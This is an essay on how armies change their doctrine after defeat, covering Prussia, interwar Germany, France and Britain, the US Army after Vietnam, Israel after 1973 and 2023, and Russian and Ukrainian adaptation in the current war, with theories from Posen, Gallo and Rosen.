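Israel also became safer, but mainly because Egypt made peace, which Israel's generals had not foreseen. In November 1977, days before Egypt's President Anwar Sadat visited Jerusalem, Gur told a newspaper, without clearance, that the visit was a deception to prepare for war. He later wrote in his diary that if his intelligence chief was right about Egypt's intentions, the army would have to ask whether its "giant budgets" since 1974 had been justified. Some Israeli policymakers argued that the outcome of the war had made Sadat's initiative possible. Bar-Joseph replies that they ignored Egypt's attempts to reach a settlement before 1973.

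He also argues that the build-up contributed significantly to Israel's economic crisis in the early 1980s. Egypt and Syria never again launched the kind of attack the enlarged army was built to resist, so nobody knows whether a smaller expansion would have been enough.

In June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization. The war went much further than the cabinet had approved and ended in a long occupation. The chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, reportedly said that having built a military machine worth billions of dollars, he had to use it. The failure was partly political, because the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, was a member of the government, and he and Eitan misled their colleagues about their aims. But Sharon, a retired general, had planned the war inside the defence establishment, and the prime minister had no independent staff able to examine the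 plan. The Agranat Commission had wanted such a staff and a clear limit on the defence minister's role in directing the army.

### The same question after October 2023

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Military Intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan of attack in 2022, but officers dismissed it as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The army's review found that they had believed Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, much as their predecessors had believed that Egypt would wait for its bombers before attacking. As in 1973, Military Intelligence was the main source of strategic assessments.

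The Agranat reforms would not necessarily have prevented the 2023 attack. Roll points out that Military Intelligence shared responsibility for Gaza with Shin Bet, the domestic security service, in 2023, whereas in 1973 it had been the only body assessing Egypt and Syria. Both agencies misjudged Hamas, as did political leaders, who had built their policy on the same belief. A second assessment is of little use when it rests on the same assumptions as the first. According to the website Lawfare, Shin Bet's inquiry into its own failure went in the opposite direction from Agranat, recommending that the agency concentrate on counterterrorism and leave warnings of war to the army.

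Israel has not yet held an official inquiry like Agranat's. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu long opposed a state commission, and in October 2026 politicians were still arguing about who should appoint its members. In November, the newly elected parliament took a first step towards setting one up, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026).

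## Which defeats produced a new doctrine?

Reformers in Prussia after 1806, in Germany after 1918 and in the United States after Vietnam replaced their doctrine because they decided it would fail again, while Israel largely kept its doctrine after 1973. France and Britain also rewrote their doctrine after the First World War, which they had won at terrible cost. These cases show how new doctrines came about and whether they suited the next war, but not how often defeat leads to reform, because historians write about them partly for their drama.

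### Prussia after 1806

On 14 October 1806 the French beat the Prussian army in battles at Jena and Auerstedt. Most of the remaining troops surrendered within weeks, and several fortresses gave up almost without a fight. Prussian infantry fought in long, close lines that fired volleys on command. At the village of Vierzehnheiligen, near Jena, one such line stood in the open for about two hours while French skirmishers shot at it from cover.

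In 1807 King Frederick William III appointed a commission under Gerhard von Scharnhorst, a general who had urged reform long before the defeat. Scharnhorst thought the army's problems went beyond tactics. French soldiers could fight in loose groups because their officers trusted them to keep fighting unsupervised, whereas Prussia disciplined its men by flogging and reserved most commissions for nobles.

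The commission investigated how officers had behaved in 1806, and most of that year's generals were no longer serving when Prussia fought France again. In 1808 the army abolished most flogging and opened commissions to educated commoners. It founded a war school in Berlin in 1810, and its 1812 drill manual taught infantry to combine skirmishers, columns and lines.

Prussia went back to war in 1813 and lost at Lützen and Bautzen in May, but this time the army stayed together, and in October it helped to beat Napoleon at Leipzig. Reform was only part of the reason, because Napoleon had lost most of an army in Russia the year before, and Russia, Austria and Sweden were now fighting on Prussia's side. Nobles soon regained their hold on the officer corps, but the war school survived, as did the general staff that grew out of Scharnhorst's work.

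### Germany after 1918

In the spring of 1918 German infantry broke deep into the British and French lines, but the German army could not bring up guns and supplies fast enough to keep advancing, and by autumn it was in retreat. The Treaty of Versailles then cut it to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft or a general staff. General Hans von Seeckt kept the general staff going under the harmless name Troop Office.

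In December 1919 Seeckt set up 57 committees to study the war. The military historian Williamson Murray quotes his instructions in *Two Lectures* (2002). Each committee was to write a short study answering four questions: what situations had come up that nobody had considered before the war, how well prewar ideas had dealt with them, what guidelines had come out of using the new weapons, and which new problems still had no solution. The last question was unusual for an official inquiry because it asked officers to report what they did not know. Seeckt wanted the work done while memories were fresh and experienced officers still held senior posts.

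The thesis *Transformation of the German Reichsheer* calls Germany the only major combatant to study the war's tactical lessons systematically. In Murray's view, the headquarters of General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, did so too.

The first part of the new field manual, Von Seeckt's *Command and Combat Use of Combined Arms*, came out on 1 September 1921. It described mobile war, in which infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft would work together and junior leaders would act on their own judgement. Seeckt had it written for the army of a modern great power, including the weapons that the treaty forbade, so German officers learned to work with tanks they did not have. In 1932 Generals Werner von Fritsch and Ludwig Beck rewrote the manual themselves. Fritsch soon became head of the army, and Beck head of its staff.

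The army tested its ideas in the field. After an exercise in the Harz mountains in January 1922, Seeckt approved of the concept but wrote that much about the tactical use of motor vehicles was still unclear, and he ordered every staff to study the report. From 1926 the army held annual manoeuvres for whole corps, formations of tens of thousands of men, according to *Interwar*, a chapter on the British and Commonwealth armies before 1939. The manoeuvres of September 1937 involved 159,000 troops and 800 tanks, and 28 soldiers died.

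Seeckt's choice of officers may have mattered as much as the manual. Most armies that shrank after the war shared the remaining posts among several groups. Seeckt favoured members of the old General Staff over everyone else, including highly decorated front-line veterans, and so put people who studied war for a living in charge of the whole army. Murray reports that the entrance examination for staff training eliminated more than 95 per cent of candidates, and that nearly half of those who passed failed the two-year course.

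The German army beat Poland in about five weeks in 1939, and its leaders then looked for faults in their own performance. In May 1940 it attacked France, which asked for an armistice within six weeks. Murray warns that historians who work backwards from the breakthrough in France tend to leave out the arguments and accidents that preceded it. The German plan was a gamble that some of the army's own generals opposed.

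Seeckt also left a good deal unchanged. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* traces the German preference for quick, decisive land battles back to the early nineteenth century, and he kept that aim while changing the methods. His four questions were about fighting, not about how Germany had come to be at war with most of the world's industrial powers. In Argyris's terms, the army applied double-loop learning to tactics but only single-loop learning to strategy. In Murray's view, the Germans repeated almost every strategic mistake of the first war in the second. They had prepared to win in central Europe and lacked the supply and intelligence services for a war that stretched from Russia to North Africa.

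### France, which had won

The French doctrine of 1914 failed badly, even though France finished on the winning side of the First World War. French infantry attacked across open ground in the war's first weeks, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. After the war, a commission under Marshal Philippe Pétain wrote a new manual, published in 1921, based on the principle that firepower dominated the battlefield.

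An attack under the new doctrine, the *methodical battle*, went forward in stages. Staff officers assembled the guns and shells and wrote a timetable. The infantry, with tanks in support, advanced a kilometre or two behind a moving curtain of shellfire and halted on a line fixed in the plan. The gunners adjusted their fire for the next stage, and after several stages the guns moved up. Senior commanders controlled the whole sequence so that no unit got ahead of its artillery.

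This was a real doctrinal reform, and it would have saved many lives in 1914. It also passes the three tests that need no hindsight, because it addressed the diagnosed cause, required the army to give up its cherished belief in the charge, and lasted nearly twenty years. But the army stopped checking whether the diagnosis still held. Murray writes that its War College closely studied the battles of 1918, but only those that supported the methodical battle. He also quotes the historian Robert Doughty, who says many French officers thought the Spanish Civil War had confirmed their doctrine.

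Dissent became harder in the 1930s. Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, published a book in 1934 calling for a professional army built around tanks. Two years later the war ministry left him off the promotion list until a politician intervened. The army's commander, General Maurice Gamelin, required officers to get the high command's approval before they published anything. André Beaufre, one of those officers, recalled that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940".

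The weakness of French doctrine became clear at Sedan, where German infantry crossed the river Meuse on the afternoon of 13 May. The French divisional commander received fresh infantry and tanks that evening, but he waited for orders, and his counter-attack began the next morning, after German tanks had crossed. A doctrine of staged attacks under central control had not prepared him to act within a few hours. At Gembloux in Belgium, the French stopped German armoured divisions that attacked their well-placed artillery head-on. The methodical battle still worked against an enemy who fought at the expected pace. Lack of equipment is a weak explanation for the defeat, since *Interwar* reports a consensus among historians that the Allies had enough to avoid disaster.

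### Britain's committee of 1932

The British army lost about three-quarters of a million men in the First World War, but by the end it had worked out how to attack successfully, and it won nine major battles in the autumn of 1918. Many of the people who knew how it had won then went back to civilian life. The army did not set up a formal committee on the lessons of the war until 1932, when the chief of the general staff asked Lieutenant General Walter Kirke to lead one.

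Kirke's committee found that an army could move on a modern battlefield only if all its arms combined to produce superior firepower. It wanted commanders to be able to operate on simple verbal orders that gave the general plan. Seeckt's officers would have agreed with nearly all of this. The next chief of the general staff circulated only a milder version of the report.

Historians disagree about how much the delay mattered. Robert Lyman (2023), in *From Victory to Defeat*, argues that few officers tried to record why the army had won, and that it never recovered the knowledge. French (2001), in *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932*, argues instead that British doctrine developed continuously through the 1920s, without waiting for Kirke. The manuals support French's view. The general staff issued four editions of its main field manual between the wars, against two each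 in Germany and France, and all four stressed cooperation between the arms.

The army did much less to train people in what it had written. It held only two corps-level exercises in the period, and brigades and divisions had about five weeks a year to practise together. Megargee (2000) writes in *The Army Before Last* that regimental commanders had so much freedom over training that each regiment in effect had its own doctrine. The army's organisation also made cooperation hard. A German divisional commander had 138 heavy machine guns, while his British counterpart had none and had to ask a higher headquarters for them. Britain had once led in tank warfare, and Searle finds in *The Great Doctrine Disaster* that its tank doctrine was coherent until 1935, when the army suppressed a new tank manual and chose to give the cavalry armoured vehicles instead of expanding its tank corps.

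The accounts conflict on promotion. Megargee describes an officer corps that distrusted anyone who studied too hard and judged units by how they looked on parade. *Interwar* reports that 79 per cent of the men who commanded divisions in the Second World War had some higher military education, up from 49 per cent in the First. Both can be true, since an army can send its officers to staff college and still give them little chance to practise what they learn.

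The British army was beaten repeatedly, in France in 1940 and then in North Africa and Malaya. The Bartholomew Committee, set up after Dunkirk, had little more influence than Kirke's. According to the website SWW Research, officials weakened many of its findings, and the head of the army promised the general who had commanded in France that the report would not fundamentally change the army's structure. Lyman thinks the army relearned the lessons of 1918 only in 1944.

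### The US Army after Vietnam

The last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973, and the government they had been defending fell two years later. About 58,000 Americans had died. The army that came home had serious problems with drugs, desertion and racial violence. After American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai, the chief of staff, General William Westmoreland, had ordered a study from the Army War College, which reported in 1970 that officers inflated their results and put their careers first.

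Civilians dealt with recruitment. Richard Nixon had promised during the 1968 election to end the draft, and in 1969 he appointed a commission under Thomas Gates, a former defence secretary. When Westmoreland told the commission that he did not want to command an army of mercenaries, Milton Friedman, one of its members, by his own account asked whether he would rather command an army of slaves. Friedman and the other economists on the commission argued that conscription was a hidden tax. If a young mechanic could earn 7,000 dollars a year and the army drafted him for 3,000, he was paying 4,000 dollars a year towards national defence, and none of it appeared in the budget. They also argued that better pay would attract volunteers, who would stay longer, so the army would spend less on training replacements.

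The commission unanimously recommended a volunteer force in 1970. Congress raised soldiers' pay the following year, and the last draftees entered at the end of 1972. By 1980 about half of the army's new recruits had scored in the lowest band the law allowed, and scores improved only after Congress raised pay sharply and the army overhauled its recruiting. Over time the army gained experienced soldiers who could handle complicated equipment.

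Officers kept control of doctrine. In July 1973 the US Army created the Training and Doctrine Command, which put one headquarters in charge of its manuals and schools. Three months after General William DePuy became its first commander, war broke out in the Middle East. Egypt and Syria used Soviet weapons and Israel used many American ones, so the war gave a preview of a battle in Europe. The two sides lost more tanks in under three weeks than the US Army kept in Europe.

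Johnson and Alessi-Friedlander (2022), in *An Alternative History of AirLand Battle, Part II*, imagine that the US Army had begun its reforms in 1970 and based them on Israel's easy victory of 1967. They suggest that by 1973 its leaders would have staked their reputations and budgets on the new ideas, and would have looked to that year's Arab-Israeli war for confirmation. This cannot be tested, but the timing did favour DePuy, who had few earlier reforms to defend.

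His 1976 manual set out a doctrine called *Active Defense*. The army expected to face a much larger Soviet force in West Germany and to have no time to mobilise, so it had to win the first battle. A light covering force would find the enemy's main thrust. Commanders would then move battalions sideways from quieter sectors until the defenders facing it were strong enough to wear the attackers down with tanks and missiles, fighting from one prepared position after another. They would keep few troops in reserve.

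Critics attacked the manual almost at once. William Lind, an aide in the US Senate, said it relied on destroying the enemy piece by piece, which suits the larger army, and neglected battles after the first. Officers doubted that battalions could move sideways in time and under fire, or that commanders would recognise the main thrust early enough. General Donn Starry, who supported the manual, came to share part of the criticism. After taking command of a corps in West Germany in 1976, he concluded that even if his troops stopped the first wave, fresh Soviet divisions would keep arriving until they broke through.

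Starry succeeded DePuy in 1977, and *AirLand Battle* replaced Active Defense in the 1982 manual. The new doctrine called for attacking the enemy's later waves before they arrived. O'Brien (2016), in *The Doctrine of Military Change*, reports that a division commander now had to influence events up to 70 kilometres beyond his front line, and a corps commander up to 150. Corps had to hit their targets within 96 hours, using aircraft and precision weapons to open gaps that ground troops could exploit. The manual also put much more emphasis on initiative and attack. Study groups in Kansas and Germany developed the ideas, and middle-ranking officers debated them in the army's professional magazines, so much of the army knew the doctrine before it became official.

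The army also changed how it trained units and managed officers' careers. From the early 1980s, battalions went to a desert base in California to fight mock battles against a resident force that used Soviet tactics. Lasers recorded the hits, and afterwards each commander reviewed his mistakes in front of his subordinates. In Vietnam, officers had often commanded a battalion for only six months. The army lengthened these tours and had central boards choose the commanders. A new school trained a small group of officers each year in planning large operations, and its graduates went to division and corps staffs.

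In 1984 the army and the air force agreed on 31 joint initiatives, under which each gave up programmes that the other could run better. That was a sacrifice for services that compete for money, though Johnson and Alessi-Friedlander say the agreement fell apart after the Cold War. But the services were also getting new tanks, helicopters and missiles from President Ronald Reagan's defence build-up, and nobody can separate the effect of the doctrine from that of the money.

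The Soviet attack never came, but in 1991 the US Army used AirLand Battle against Iraq, and the ground war lasted a hundred hours. The Americans and their allies had overwhelming advantages in equipment, training and air power, so the victory is weak evidence of how the doctrine would have done in Germany. American officers saw the victory as confirmation of nearly two decades of work, and Johnson and Alessi-Friedlander think it left them with little reason to look for faults.

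### The war the army put aside

None of this prepared the army to fight the kind of war it had just lost. The 1976 manual barely covered counterinsurgency, the effort to defeat guerrillas and win over the population they live among, and the army's schools taught little of it. General Jack Keane, the army's second most senior officer when the Iraq war began, said in 2006 that the army had made a bad decision when it purged itself of everything to do with insurgency because that was how it had lost in Vietnam.

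The army may have had less to purge than Keane implied. *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018) identifies five changes in army doctrine between 1945 and 2001. Active Defense and AirLand Battle changed how the army fought, but its counterinsurgency doctrine of the 1960s changed its principles more than its practice. Most units in Vietnam kept trying to find and destroy enemy forces in battle.

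US Army officers disagreed about why they had lost in Vietnam. Colonel Harry Summers argued in an influential 1982 book that the army had paid too much attention to guerrillas and should have concentrated on cutting South Vietnam off from the North. Andrew Krepinevich, another officer, argued in 1986 that the army had lost because it never took counterinsurgency seriously. Summers's view suited an army that wanted to prepare for war in Europe, so its popularity is weak evidence for it, though it may still be right. Putting Europe first was sensible, because defeat in Germany would have been far worse than defeat in another Vietnam. But keeping one good counterinsurgency manual and a small school would have cost very little, so the army's neglect of the subject is harder to defend.

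In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, and by the summer they were fighting insurgents. Units improvised, with some holding local elections and repairing power stations while others raided houses at night and detained many men, which probably created new enemies. The army and the marines did not publish a full counterinsurgency manual until December 2006.

Doctrine was only part of the problem in Iraq. The United States had sent too few troops to keep order and had disbanded the Iraqi army, which put hundreds of thousands of armed men out of work. In Afghanistan it had the new manual and, by 2010, about 100,000 troops, yet the Taliban retook the country in 2021. If no doctrine could have won those wars, the generals who resolved after Vietnam to stay out of such conflicts had drawn a reasonable lesson. But presidents decide whether to go to war, and the generals had left the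 army unprepared for one who chose to fight this kind of war.

| Army and shock | Diagnosis | Change | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia: Jena and Auerstedt, 1806 | Scharnhorst's commission: rigid tactics and soldiers whom officers did not trust | Flexible infantry tactics, less flogging, commissions for educated commoners | 1813–15: lost battles but held together, and won with allies |
| Germany: defeat in 1918 | Seeckt's 57 committees: how the fighting had changed | Mobile combined-arms manual, large manoeuvres, staff officers in charge | 1939–41: quick victories; by 1945, total defeat in a war it could not sustain |
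| France: huge losses in a war it won | Pétain's commission: firepower rules the battlefield | Methodical battle under central control, little room for dissent | 1940: too slow at Sedan, effective at Gembloux |
| Britain: huge losses in a war it won | Kirke Committee, 1932: all arms must combine | Sound manuals, little training to match | 1940–42: repeated defeats |
| United States: Vietnam | Army: unready for a Soviet attack. Gates Commission: the draft was a hidden tax | Active Defense, then AirLand Battle; realistic exercises; a volunteer force | 1991: rapid victory in Iraq. From 2003: unprepared for insurgents |

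## What has the war in Ukraine shown about learning from failure?

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and most outside observers expected it to take Kyiv within days. Ukrainian forces stopped the Russian army short of the capital and drove it back near Kharkiv and Kherson that autumn. Seeckt's officers had studied their defeat in peacetime, but the Russian army had to study its failures while still fighting. Other armies could follow the war almost daily on video, so it also gives evidence on whether soldiers learn from another army's failures.

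### An army reformed halfway

The Russian army that failed in 2022 was the product of a reform. In 2008 Russia beat Georgia in 16 days, but so clumsily that the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, set out to remake its army. He cut the army's size, replaced big divisions with smaller units kept at full strength, and tried to build up its corps of sergeants. President Vladimir Putin sacked Serdyukov in 2012, and his successor did little to extend the reforms.

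In *The Future Russian Way of War* (Muzyka, Bendett and Golts, 2025), Aleksandr Golts argues that the new army suited short local wars and that the Kremlin, after seizing Crimea easily in 2014, wrongly believed it could do anything. Meanwhile, the military colleges kept teaching officers to fight with a mass army of called-up reservists that no longer existed.

After the defeats of autumn 2022, Russia called up 300,000 reservists and recruited about 50,000 prisoners, and it later paid volunteers very large sums. Golts suspects that the generals had advised Putin to return to the only model they knew. If so, Russia responded to defeat with more of the same on a huge scale, and changed its army to fit the doctrine that its military colleges had never stopped teaching.

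### How the lessons travelled

Other changes came from the front. *How Russia Recovered*, an October 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article by Dara Massicot, a specialist on the Russian armed forces, describes them. Soldiers fixed extra armour to their vehicles, found new ways to hide, attacked in small groups, and shared what worked through social media and home-made manuals. In 2022 the command sent staff officers and researchers to headquarters near the front, where they read commanders' logs and interviewed troops. They reported to the general staff, the academies and the arms manufacturers. More than 20 commissions in Moscow worked to carry out the recommendations, and in three years the army made over 450 interim changes to its combat manuals.

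Russia changed its procurement because much of its equipment was bad. Inspectors who checked hundreds of electronic warfare systems, which jam drones and radios, found defects in 30 per cent. The defence ministry loosened its development rules, and manufacturers sent engineers to occupied Ukraine to repair equipment and see how it performed. The ministry also set up Rubikon, a unit that tests drones, fights with them and works out tactics that other drone units then learn. Volunteers had been raising money for drones and building them since 2022, and the state gradually drew them in. The Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned* calls this mixture of official and volunteer bodies a "hybrid learning system" and rates it Russia's most important military innovation since the invasion.

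Instructors also changed their courses to teach small assaults under constant drone surveillance, and lieutenants got two extra months of training. Some junior officers learned to work out for themselves how to reach an objective, which is unusual in an army that relies on detailed orders.

### Adaptation or reform?

Most of Russia's changes were adaptations. Better jamming, glide bombs and thousands of cheap drones helped it pursue its existing aim of wearing the enemy down with firepower and numbers. The nearest thing to doctrinal reform was the move from massed armoured attacks to small assault teams. Russian strategists admitted in print that the old formations no longer brought success, and the army added the new method to its training. But the changes to the manuals were provisional, and commanders put off the full rewrite until after the war. Dyson and colleagues call this halfway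 stage "advanced single-loop learning".

Massicot was cautious about the word "reform". In RFE/RL's *Four Years Of The Ukraine Invasion* (February 2026), she said that reform requires an army to acknowledge its problems, and that she saw no willingness to acknowledge problems with conditions at the front.

Russian command changed least. Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili argue in RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* (2026) that the Kremlin sees initiative by junior commanders as a political threat, so it rewards obedience even though this slows decisions. Teaching officers to take initiative is not doctrinal reform if they are punished for it, because a lieutenant who learns at a training centre to decide for himself will soon stop when he sees colleagues punished for doing so.

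### The errors Russia repeated

Russian officials were much better at collecting lessons than at acting on them. They recommended overhauling quality control in the arms industry, but this had not happened by late 2025. Military doctors learned much about treating wounds, yet HIV infections among frontline soldiers surged, partly because field hospitals reused syringes. Some training centres still taught outdated methods. Golts says new recruits went into action after two or three weeks of basic training. Neighbouring units failed to coordinate, and some commanders punished men by tying them to trees. Konrad Muzyka, another contributor to the report, describes commanders sending waves of barely trained men forward to exhaust the defenders before better troops attacked. According to RFE/RL, more than 1.2 million Russians had been killed or wounded by February 2026.

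Another weakness, according to Minniti and Pili, is that officers hide bad news from superiors who punish it. Interviewing soldiers directly avoids some of this problem. Even so, the 450 changes to the manuals do not show how good the information behind them was.

The Russian army could correct mistakes only up to a certain level. A commission could rewrite the rules for artillery, but no officer could safely report that the invasion had been a mistake. Muzyka therefore thinks the army will most likely conclude, at least in the short term, that mass and firepower work. Massicot expects a thorough review after the war, since officials are already discussing one that would run into the mid-2030s. She also notes that the lessons of Afghanistan and Syria stayed with the small groups who had fought there.

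### Ukraine: quick units, slower army

Ukrainian drone units often update their software daily and change their tactics every week or two, according to Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, in the Lowy Institute's *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions* (2026). His best example is air defence. Russia was attacking Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones, which cost as little as $35,000 each, while an American Patriot missile costs over $3 million. By late 2024 Ukraine was using small interceptor drones, at $1,000 to $5,000 each, that brought down about 70 per cent of the Shaheds they were sent against. By March 2026 the average was above 90 per cent.

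Good ideas spread less easily between Ukrainian units. Two years into the war, Ryan wrote in *Early in the War, Moscow Struggled to Shift Gears* that Ukraine was better at inventing things than at passing them on to the whole force. This is partly because many brigades buy their own equipment. Buying this way is fast, but the Wavell Room, a British military website, describes brigades competing for the output of a small defence industry. Those with a strong social media following, or a high score in the army's points system for kills, can buy what they need while others go short. The government has since taken back some control.

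Nine commanders told the Kyiv Independent that officers sent false reports up the chain of command and blamed others for failures. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced a platform for collecting and applying combat experience across the forces. That is sensible, but *Rapid cycle Learning For Effective Remedial Action And Dissemination* (2023), a study of Ukrainian bomb-disposal teams, found that most systems of this kind fall short even when soldiers' lives depend on them.

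An army under attack also has very little time to train people in what it has learned, however strong its reasons for learning. In RUSI's *Four years of war in Ukraine* (2026), an analyst explained that the Ukrainian units that succeeded with new attack tactics had spent less time in the front line, and so had been able to practise. Their successes were very small, and it was unclear whether the army could repeat them on a broader front.

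### Ryan's case against the watching armies

Western armies have had time to learn from the war in Ukraine, but Ryan argues that they have wasted it, because armed forces are good at improving within their doctrine and bad at questioning it. He criticises headquarters, ministries and politicians rather than units, many of which have studied the war eagerly.

Ryan blames promotion first. Decades of peacetime routine and stability operations have favoured disciplined officers who avoid risk and handle bureaucracy well over restless ones who challenge assumptions. He calls the first group "regulators" and the second "ratcatchers". Procurement takes years and leans towards small numbers of expensive machines. Officers readily absorb lessons that confirm what they already believe and explain away the rest. They also lack humility, which he thinks may be the most fundamental obstacle.

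His main evidence concerns drones. Reporters for Defense One found in 2024 that the US Marine Corps had not directly interviewed any Ukrainian military personnel and that the navy could not describe how it was studying the war. The US Army did not announce until 2026 that it would rewrite all its doctrine on drones. The Pentagon's first reported enquiry about buying Ukrainian interceptors came in March 2026, about a year and a half after Ukraine had shown that they worked. By then the United States was at war with Iran and had to ask Ukraine for help against Iran's Shahed drones.

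Ryan also describes a Ukrainian attack in which 200 to 300 drones swept an area before the infantry moved, and two battalions advanced ten to twelve kilometres. He says no Western army can do this.

The delay over cheap interceptors is well documented, but it is mostly a failure to buy them. Buying them would have been adaptation, so the delay does not show that Western officers refuse to rethink how they fight. The attack with massed drones is more direct evidence about doctrine, but the account comes from the commander of the regiment that carried it out. Ryan also says the deficit is not a matter of resources, but then reports that cost-cutting has reduced the Australian Army's money for innovation.

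### Too early, or the wrong war

In *The false lessons of modern war*, published in the British Army Review in 2023, William Owen doubted that there was much to learn from Ukraine. He argued that lessons come from analysis, not observation, and that an army which understood land warfare would find few surprises there. Metcalf (2023), a US Army colonel, compared this view with that of Katie Crombe and John Nagl, who wanted the US Army to learn from the war as it had from the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. He agreed with Owen that drones and battlefield surveillance were not new, and with Crombe and Nagl that their combination was speeding up war.

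Owen's position has weakened since 2023, but the case against copying Ukraine has held up better. General Nick Carter, a former head of the British armed forces, argues in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026) that Ukraine uses drones largely because it is short of artillery and infantry, and that the result has been stalemate. He compares drones with the tank, which the British first used in 1916 but did not learn to combine properly with infantry, guns and aircraft until 1918. An army that already has plenty of artillery would gain less from copying Ukraine's use of drones.

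Lessons from Ukraine may also not suit a war elsewhere. In *America’s Drone Delusion* (2025), Justin Bronk accepts that small drones cause up to 70 per cent of casualties on some parts of the front. But he argues that advanced aircraft, warships and missiles would decide a war with China in the Pacific, and that the United States could lose its narrow lead in these weapons by spending money on drones. Gentile similarly believes that lessons from counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan nearly led the US Army into serious mistakes in how it organised and equipped itself.

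Ryan concedes that lessons tied closely to one war are hard to apply elsewhere, while general ones can be too bland to help. But he objects when armies use this as an excuse for not separating the two. The war with Iran partly supports his view. It was fought in a different place, but the same drones appeared, so at least the lesson about cheap interceptors carried over. It is much weaker evidence about attacks led by hundreds of drones, which depend on a front like Ukraine's.

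A more modest approach starts with the army that has to use the lesson. HCSS's *Lessons That Transfer* (2026) takes four observations from Ukraine, including constant battlefield surveillance, and considers how they apply to European armies, given the troops and equipment those armies will have within three to five years.

### Learning from someone else's shock

Although it is easy to read about another army's disaster, acting on it can be as hard as acting on one's own, because officers still have to give up programmes, habits and career paths that they value. In *Other People's Wars*, Brent Sterling studied American officers who observed four foreign wars between 1854 and 1973.

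The observers often came home with useful findings, as Yang recounts in a review of the book, but their superiors used them to support existing plans. After the Crimean War, Secretary of War Jefferson Davis and some army leaders cited the Russian defence as an argument for more masonry forts, paying little attention to how badly the attackers had coordinated. In the 1930s the US Army Air Corps ignored the way German aircraft supported ground troops in Spain, because it was interested in strategic bombing. The same temptation exists now. Bolton and Nagl, in *Innovation and Adaptation*, conclude that each year of the war in Ukraine has reinforced the principles of mission command, under which commanders set the aim and let subordinates choose the method. They may well be right, but the US Army already believed in mission command, which makes the lesson easy for it to accept.

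The exception in Sterling's book is the US Army, which drew lessons from the 1973 war, and the pressure to change came from the army's own defeat in Vietnam.

A shock in another country leaves a ministry with no bereaved families to face and ends no careers there, so anyone who wants to postpone change usually can. In 2023 a Russian radar aircraft came under attack on an airfield near Minsk, 200 kilometres from Ukraine. Ryan points out that three years later the US Air Force lost one of its own radar aircraft, which it had left parked in the open at a base in Saudi Arabia.

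## What explains whether a defeat changes doctrine?

Some armies rewrote their doctrine after a defeat and others mostly bought more of what they already had, so defeat alone does not explain doctrinal change. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about what else matters. Most study why armies change how they fight, often in peacetime, and treat defeat as one possible cause among several.

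Adam Grissom's 2006 survey is still the usual guide to this research. As Griffin (2017) recounts in *Military Innovation Studies*, Grissom found four schools. One looks at relations between politicians and officers, one at rivalry between services, such as an army and an air force, one at rivalry between the branches of a single service, and one at culture. Grissom complained that all four describe change mainly as something senior people impose. Soldiers at the front also make changes. In the Spanish Civil War, German crews used 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns against tanks. An army review rejected the gun for that job in 1937, but crews used it against tanks again in the Second World War.

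### Posen: threats, politicians and dissenting officers

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, a 1984 study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Posen combined organisation theory, which concerns how large institutions behave, with balance of power theory, which concerns how states respond to threats. From the first he expected that an army left to itself would keep its existing doctrine, and from the second that politicians would intervene when they felt threatened.

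*Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, explains why officers value stability. In most years an army has no reliable test of its methods, and exercises big enough to resemble a campaign are too expensive to hold often. A mistake in war can end the country's independence. In combat, units have to trust one another to follow the manual, so a mediocre doctrine that everyone knows may be safer than a better one introduced at the last minute. Officers also have only one possible employer, which discourages them from arguing in public.

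In Posen's account, a defeat or a growing threat breaks this pattern by alarming politicians. They can't write a doctrine themselves, so they look for officers with unconventional ideas, whom he calls mavericks, and back them against their superiors.

His best evidence is British air defence. The leaders of the Royal Air Force (RAF) favoured bombers. In December 1937 a civilian minister, Sir Thomas Inskip, pressed the government to put fighters first, and Air Marshal Hugh Dowding built the system of radar, control rooms and fighter squadrons that held off the German air force in 1940. Britain had not lost a war, so the threat from Germany was enough to change doctrine. But the RAF had run an air defence organisation since the 1920s, and the politicians were choosing between ideas that officers had already developed.

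Germany after 1918 is the strongest counter-example. It had lost a war and had dangerous neighbours, but its politicians had almost nothing to do with Seeckt's committees. The officers questioned their own methods without anyone forcing them.

Gallo tested the part about politicians by comparing the US Army with the US Marine Corps from 1945 to 2001. Both answered to the same government and faced broadly similar threats and technology, so differences between them must come from something else. Only one of the army's five changes of doctrine came during a war. The marines made two big changes. After 1945 they worked out how to land troops by helicopter, because an atomic bomb could destroy a fleet massed off a beach. After Vietnam they adopted a doctrine of rapid manoeuvre.

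Gallo concluded that threats best explain when the services changed, and that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for change. He also found that each service tried to monopolise one kind of warfare, and that services facing more complicated problems revised their doctrine more often.

Gallo's finding seriously weakens the claim that armies need a push from politicians, but politicians still mattered because they chose the enemies, set the budgets and ended the draft. He also studied two services of one very rich country, both with large staffs whose job is to write doctrine, and an army without such staffs may need the push more. Gallo was an army officer and the army paid for his degree. That is no reason to reject his evidence, though his employer would like the conclusion.

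### Rosen: generals who open careers

Stephen Rosen, another American political scientist, explained doctrinal change mainly through the officers themselves. *An Army Transformed* (2010), by the army officer Suzanne Nielsen, summarises his argument; it was published by the Strategic Studies Institute, a US Army research centre. In Rosen's account, a few respected senior officers form a new idea of how to win. They then create a promotion path for younger officers who practise it, so that specialising in the new method no longer ends a career. Those younger officers eventually run the service.

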